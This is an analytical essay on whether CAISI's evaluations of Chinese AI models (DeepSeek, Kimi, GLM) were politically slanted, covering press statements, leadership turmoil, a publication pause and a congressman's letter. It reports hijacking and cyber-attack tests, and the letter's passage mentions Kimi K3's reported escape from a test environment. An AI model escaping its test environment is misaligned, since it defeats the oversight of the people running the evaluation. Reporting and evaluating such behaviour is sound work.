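2. Could a different result have changed the decision?
3. Do the headlines match the data?
4. Does the government publish results that it would rather not have?

Bad timing is weak evidence of a laboratory's motives, because the laboratory doesn't control when ministers act or whether they listen to it. Readers can learn more from what it chooses to put at the top of a page and what it leaves out.

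### What the White House told CAISI to look for

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, ten weeks before CAISI's first evaluation. Under the plan, CAISI was to study Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of their "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, later quoted this instruction in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026).

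This wording specifies which country's models CAISI should check and assumes that someone can list the party's talking points. It leaves the result open, because a model could repeat none of them. A model could also repeat a talking point that is true, such as that China has the world's longest high-speed railway network.

CAISI's first evaluation avoided this problem by counting only "inaccurate and misleading" narratives. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, it described its score more loosely, as the average percentage of party talking points that a model aligned with, though it referred readers to the earlier method. Under the looser description, a heavily censored model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square could score well because it repeats no talking points.

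In both evaluations, CAISI also put its questions to American models, which the quoted instruction did not require. The results for Kimi were milder than the instruction might suggest. Kimi aligned with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese but 7% in English, and CAISI described it in its key findings as "relatively uncensored" in English, Spanish and Arabic.

NIST's list of CAISI's duties is more slanted than the instruction on talking points. When CAISI tests commercial systems under voluntary agreements, it is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. In "adversaries'" systems, it is to look for potential vulnerabilities, possible backdoors and "malign foreign influence". The label "adversary" comes from foreign policy, so test results cannot change it. CAISI is also to help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards, which is an odd duty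 for a body that evaluates American companies' foreign competitors.

The words "as appropriate" let officials withhold a result without disobeying the plan. NIST's September 2025 press release left those words out and described the plan as an order to conduct research and publish.

### Timing, and whether a better score would have mattered

Most of the device bans came before CAISI had published anything on Chinese models, and the purchasing bans depend on who made a model. If CAISI had found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models were harder to hijack than GPT-5, Australia would still have had its reason for banning the app, because prompts would still have gone to China. Congress might have had a slightly harder time passing its ban that December, but the ban's text would not have needed to change.

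The evaluations therefore did little to inform these decisions, and the government made little use of them as justification either. By the time DHS signed its order against DeepSeek on 24 July 2026, CAISI had published five evaluations of Chinese models, two of them on DeepSeek. None is among the order's reported sources. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 but published the results on 12 December, four days after President Trump announced the H200 sales. If CAISI had been producing arguments on demand, it would presumably have had this evaluation ready before the announcement.

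A CAISI test may have affected a decision about an American developer. In the summer of 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their hacking abilities, then lifted them about two weeks later. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes Anthropic as saying that CAISI researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the company's account is right, a bad result could have kept the controls in place. No Chinese developer has had a comparable chance to get a restriction lifted by passing a test.

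According to NIST's list of AI news, CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluation when agencies buy AI through USAi, the GSA's platform for government users. A supplier could lose a sale because of a poor score, but DeepSeek can't benefit from a good one while the DHS order is in force.

### Lutnick's statement and the text beneath it

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement appears above the key findings in the September 2025 press release. "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," he said. He said the weakness "isn't just technical" and showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

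"Trailing far behind" is a fair description of DeepSeek V3.1's results on the hacking tests, but the model almost matched the best American model on general knowledge and beat Opus 4 in science and mathematics. The release says that DeepSeek's shortcomings "may pose a risk" to users and national security, while Lutnick made the same claim without the word "may".

He also generalized from DeepSeek to "foreign AI," although CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company. It had no results for Mistral in France, for example. Officials in Japan or Brazil could use the same sentence to argue against buying American models such as GPT-5.

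The slant in the September 2025 press release extended beyond the politician's quotation, which most readers probably discount. NIST was responsible for the rest of the page, including the words "Shortcomings and Risks" in the title and the claim in the summary that DeepSeek lags on cost. That claim was based on a single pair of models.

NIST presented the later results more neutrally. Its pages on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 quote no politicians and have titles that give no verdict. The page on GLM-5.2 describes the model's safeguards and security as "mixed", which matches the data.

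Some summaries still do not match the data well. CAISI said Kimi K2 Thinking had improved only modestly in cyber and mathematics, the fields with the largest gains. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI opened their assessment of Kimi K3 with the finding that it was "significantly below" the frontier. Their summary does not mention that K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, which showed that it could break into a weakly defended company network unaided. That result appears in the last section. UK AISI also signed this text, so American politics is not an obvious explanation for the omission.

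### Results that didn't suit Washington

Each of the five assessments of Chinese models that CAISI published up to July 2026 contains something awkward for a government that wants buyers to choose American AI.

| Assessment | Awkward result | Where readers find it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1, September 2025 | V3.1 beat OpenAI's open-weight model on six of eight benchmarks | Missing from the press release |
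| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | More Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier | Opening summary |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | V4 cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks | Key findings |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | GLM was probably the best open-weight model and resisted hijacking better than other Chinese models | Key findings |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | K3 completed a full network attack once | Detailed results |

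The cost finding for V4 is hard to explain if CAISI was working to help American companies. Price is one of the main reasons American businesses adopt Chinese models, and the finding reversed a claim NIST had made in a press release with the Secretary's name on it. CAISI gave the finding its own section, though the headline was about capability and it could have left the finding out. It did this about a week after the White House had reportedly removed the centre's new director.

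The favourable parts of the GLM-5.2 assessment are similar evidence. CAISI reported that the model helped to build exploits and blocked fewer biology questions than American models, but it also reported the model's resistance to hijacking, a finding that weakened a widely quoted criticism of Chinese AI.

CAISI's advance commitment to its benchmarks for V4 deserves less credit than these results, because CAISI announced the commitment in the same document as the scores, so outsiders have to take its word for it. CAISI could easily fix this by posting the list of benchmarks before testing. To keep a private test secret, it could post a cryptographic hash of the test file, a short code that would later prove the file hadn't changed.

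The work with Britain is a better check because UK AISI's staff don't answer to Lutnick. If CAISI had exaggerated GLM-5.2's cyber lag, UK AISI's separate estimates should have been shorter. One was also four months, and the other was longer.

This check covers only cyber. The institutes also share some methods, such as using item response theory to combine scores, so they could make the same mistake. UK AISI did not repeat CAISI's estimate that V4 was eight months behind overall, and most independent estimates of the gap that spring were shorter.

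### Two directors in one spring and summer

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that the White House removed him four days into the job, and that observers attributed the move partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In Mitchell's gentler account, the department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July after about three months.

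Two weeks after NIST (2026) announced his confirmation as its director, Arvind Raman, the former dean of engineering at Purdue University, also became acting director of CAISI. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, found that the centre still had no permanent leader.

White House officials had gained more say over CAISI. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that, around April, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage the centre. By November, former officials had told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

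| Date, 2026 | Change in control | Chinese-model assessment |
|---|---|---|
| April | Burns removed, Fall chosen; Lutnick reportedly invites Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage | |
| 1 May | | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| May | The Commerce Department takes details of testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft off its website | |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports an order to pause publication | |
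| 17 July | | GLM-5.2 |
| 20 July | News of Fall's resignation; Raman becomes acting director | |
| 23 July | | Kimi K3, with UK AISI |
| 17 September | | GLM-5.3 |
| October | Plan for three senior officials to answer to Kratsios and Cairncross | |

This is strong evidence that politicians can control CAISI, but it isn't evidence that they changed a score. The reported quarrel over Burns was about Anthropic, an American company. The critics quoted by the Associated Press feared that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the American technology industry, which is different from exaggerating the faults of Chinese models.

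The director's predecessor lasted four days, so the director and staff have an obvious reason to avoid annoying the White House. Their caution might show only in tests they never proposed, which outsiders can't count. Under this pressure, they still published some favorable results, including V4's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

Supporters of the new arrangement argue that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money than its current $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The White House told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the change necessary. Both arguments could be true, but neither requires the White House to decide which results the public sees.

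### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models before release. A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the newspaper's account. The instruction came amid concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models for the government.

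The executive order gave CISA, the Treasury and the NSA the job of setting up a classified testing process, according to the Brennan Center. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed this duplicated CAISI's work. The pause looks more like part of a struggle over who tests American models than an attempt to hide favorable results about Chinese ones.

Republicans objected too. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the reported order. He praised CAISI for showing "in a public fashion" how leading Chinese models compared with American ones (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

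CAISI then published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 within a week of each other in July. NIST's pages on them don't mention the order or explain how CAISI could publish despite it. The most likely explanation is that the pause applied mainly to reviews of American models that companies had shared in confidence. Anyone could download GLM-5.2, so a report on it didn't reveal any company's secrets. Officials may also have cleared each report separately, or relaxed the pause after complaints like Budd's.

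The dates fit all of these explanations. CAISI completed its work on GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published nine days later, which is long enough for a political review or ordinary editing. The Kimi K3 evaluation differed because UK AISI was a joint author and could have published its own results if Washington had objected.

Publishing reports on Chinese models while withholding those on American ones would be a serious form of selection, even if every number were correct, because readers would see one side's faults in detail. The July documents only partly fit this description. CAISI gave scores for three named American models alongside GLM-5.2, but the Kimi K3 assessment gave an average for unnamed American models.

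Delays had drawn complaints before the order. CNAS wrote in June that CAISI had published all three of its first assessments weeks or months after the models were released and the technical work was finished. This can't be right for V4, which CAISI tested in April and reported on 1 May. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the five weeks between release and publication included at least some of the testing and the month covered by the download figures.

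The centre published on GLM-5.3 in September, so the Associated Press's November report that it had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. By early December, NIST had issued advice on handling incidents during AI training and was inviting comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. The private company Scale released a chemistry benchmark in October through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

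The public evidently still gets methods and guidance, but results for particular models appear less predictably, and officials have not explained the policy behind this. NIST's December list shows no assessment of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which UK AISI tested and wrote about that month. However, the list also omits GLM-5.3, so it isn't a complete record.

### Khanna's letter and the missing propaganda scores

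Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August 2026. He asked why the White House had "ousted" both directors, why the department had removed details of the testing agreements and why officials had blocked assessment reports. He also asked how the department would respond to Kimi K3's weak safeguards and reported escape from a test environment, and how it would measure the risks of Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director. He also asked whether CAISI would test future models for party propaganda.

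The letter isn't consistent about Fall. Its opening says he resigned, as Mitchell reported, but its first question says the White House forced him out.

Khanna was right that the propaganda scores had disappeared. CAISI published one for Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, but its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro and its key findings on GLM-5.2 had none, and the Kimi K3 assessment covered only cyber. The V4 report came out more than a month before the publication order, and Fall had taken over by then, so neither the order nor the lack of a permanent director can explain why the scores first went missing.

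The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' press release, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), repeats the letter's charge that CAISI "refused" to publish these findings, which assumes that CAISI had findings to publish. CAISI may have run the questions on V4 and withheld the answers, which would be suppression. It may also not have run them at all, which could be due to a small budget or a decision to concentrate on cyber.

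Either way, the omission doesn't fit the theory that CAISI publishes whatever makes Chinese models look bad. Testing for propaganda would have been an easy way to do that, and the White House had specifically asked for it. Officials might have wanted to avoid offending Beijing, reportedly the reason they held off on blacklisting DeepSeek, but no public evidence connects that concern to CAISI.

Khanna asked for answers by 1 September. Neither he nor Lutnick appears to have published any reply. In November the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

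### Did CAISI bias its measurements?

Critics can point out that CAISI's set-up lowered DeepSeek V4's score on SWE-bench Verified by about five points more than it lowered Opus 4.6's, compared with the scores DeepSeek reported. CAISI also designed two of the tests on which V4 did worst.

The effect is probably small. SWE-bench Verified is one of two software benchmarks, and software is one of five equally weighted fields, so an extra five points on it would raise V4's plain average by only half a point. The gap with GPT-5.5 was 20 points. If V4 also lost five points in the same way on both PortBench and the hacking challenges, the total correction would be two points, a tenth of the gap.

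CAISI's best defence is that it ran the models it tested through the same agent program and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores. Nobody has shown that CAISI altered a result, and the British findings on GLM-5.2 agree with CAISI's. The present evidence does not support the charge of deliberate bias.

CAISI could still make its work easier to trust by listing what changed in each page update. NIST's pages on DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 Pro and Kimi K3 all carry an "updated" date but no such list.

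### Did it choose its questions selectively?

CAISI focused on Chinese models largely because the White House told it to. The AI Action Plan called for evaluating models for Chinese Communist Party talking points, but not for those of any other party or country. CAISI's first evaluation included no Google model and only one American open-weight model. Buyers could not use CAISI's work to learn which suppliers were safe regardless of nationality.

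The government can make a good case for focusing on Chinese models. NIST doesn't have to test every country's products equally, and a state may reasonably spend a small testing budget on products from a country whose hackers attack it. Chinese developers generally don't let CAISI examine their models before release, as American developers do, so public testing of Chinese models fills a gap. UK AISI also studies Chinese models, and few people would call its work propaganda.

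This justifies evaluating Chinese models, but not every conclusion drawn from the evaluations. CAISI's evaluations can show that Chinese models have faults, but not that the faults are peculiar to Chinese models unless CAISI tests a wide range of other models in the same way. In 2025, CAISI compared DeepSeek mainly with the strongest closed American models, which is more useful for assessing national rivalry than for making procurement decisions.

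CAISI's choice of tests did not always help American companies. It compared costs again in 2026, and the result had changed. It also reran hijacking tests on a Chinese model, which did well. Its questions had a national focus, but staff seem to have been free to report what they found.

### Did other people use the results selectively?

People in both parties have overgeneralized the evaluations' findings or quoted them selectively. Lutnick used results for one company to warn about foreign AI. CNAS applied the "12 times" hijacking ratio to DeepSeek agents in general, nine months after CAISI had measured it on a single model. Khanna quoted the joint finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but left out the same document's main conclusion, that K3 was much worse at them than the best American models.

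Readers could also choose between two accurate statements from UK AISI that suited different policies. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465*, an AI research newsletter, that the institute had found that the gap in cyber capabilities between open and closed models had shrunk. Three days later, the joint assessment placed Kimi K3 "significantly below" the frontier.

Khanna could fairly answer that K3's weak safeguards are dangerous however far behind it is, and that a letter to a minister needn't summarise a whole evaluation. CNAS had no newer government figure to cite. Lutnick has less of an excuse, because CAISI worked for his department and his statement was published above its findings. He could have asked its staff whether they had tested "foreign AI" before he told the public to avoid it.
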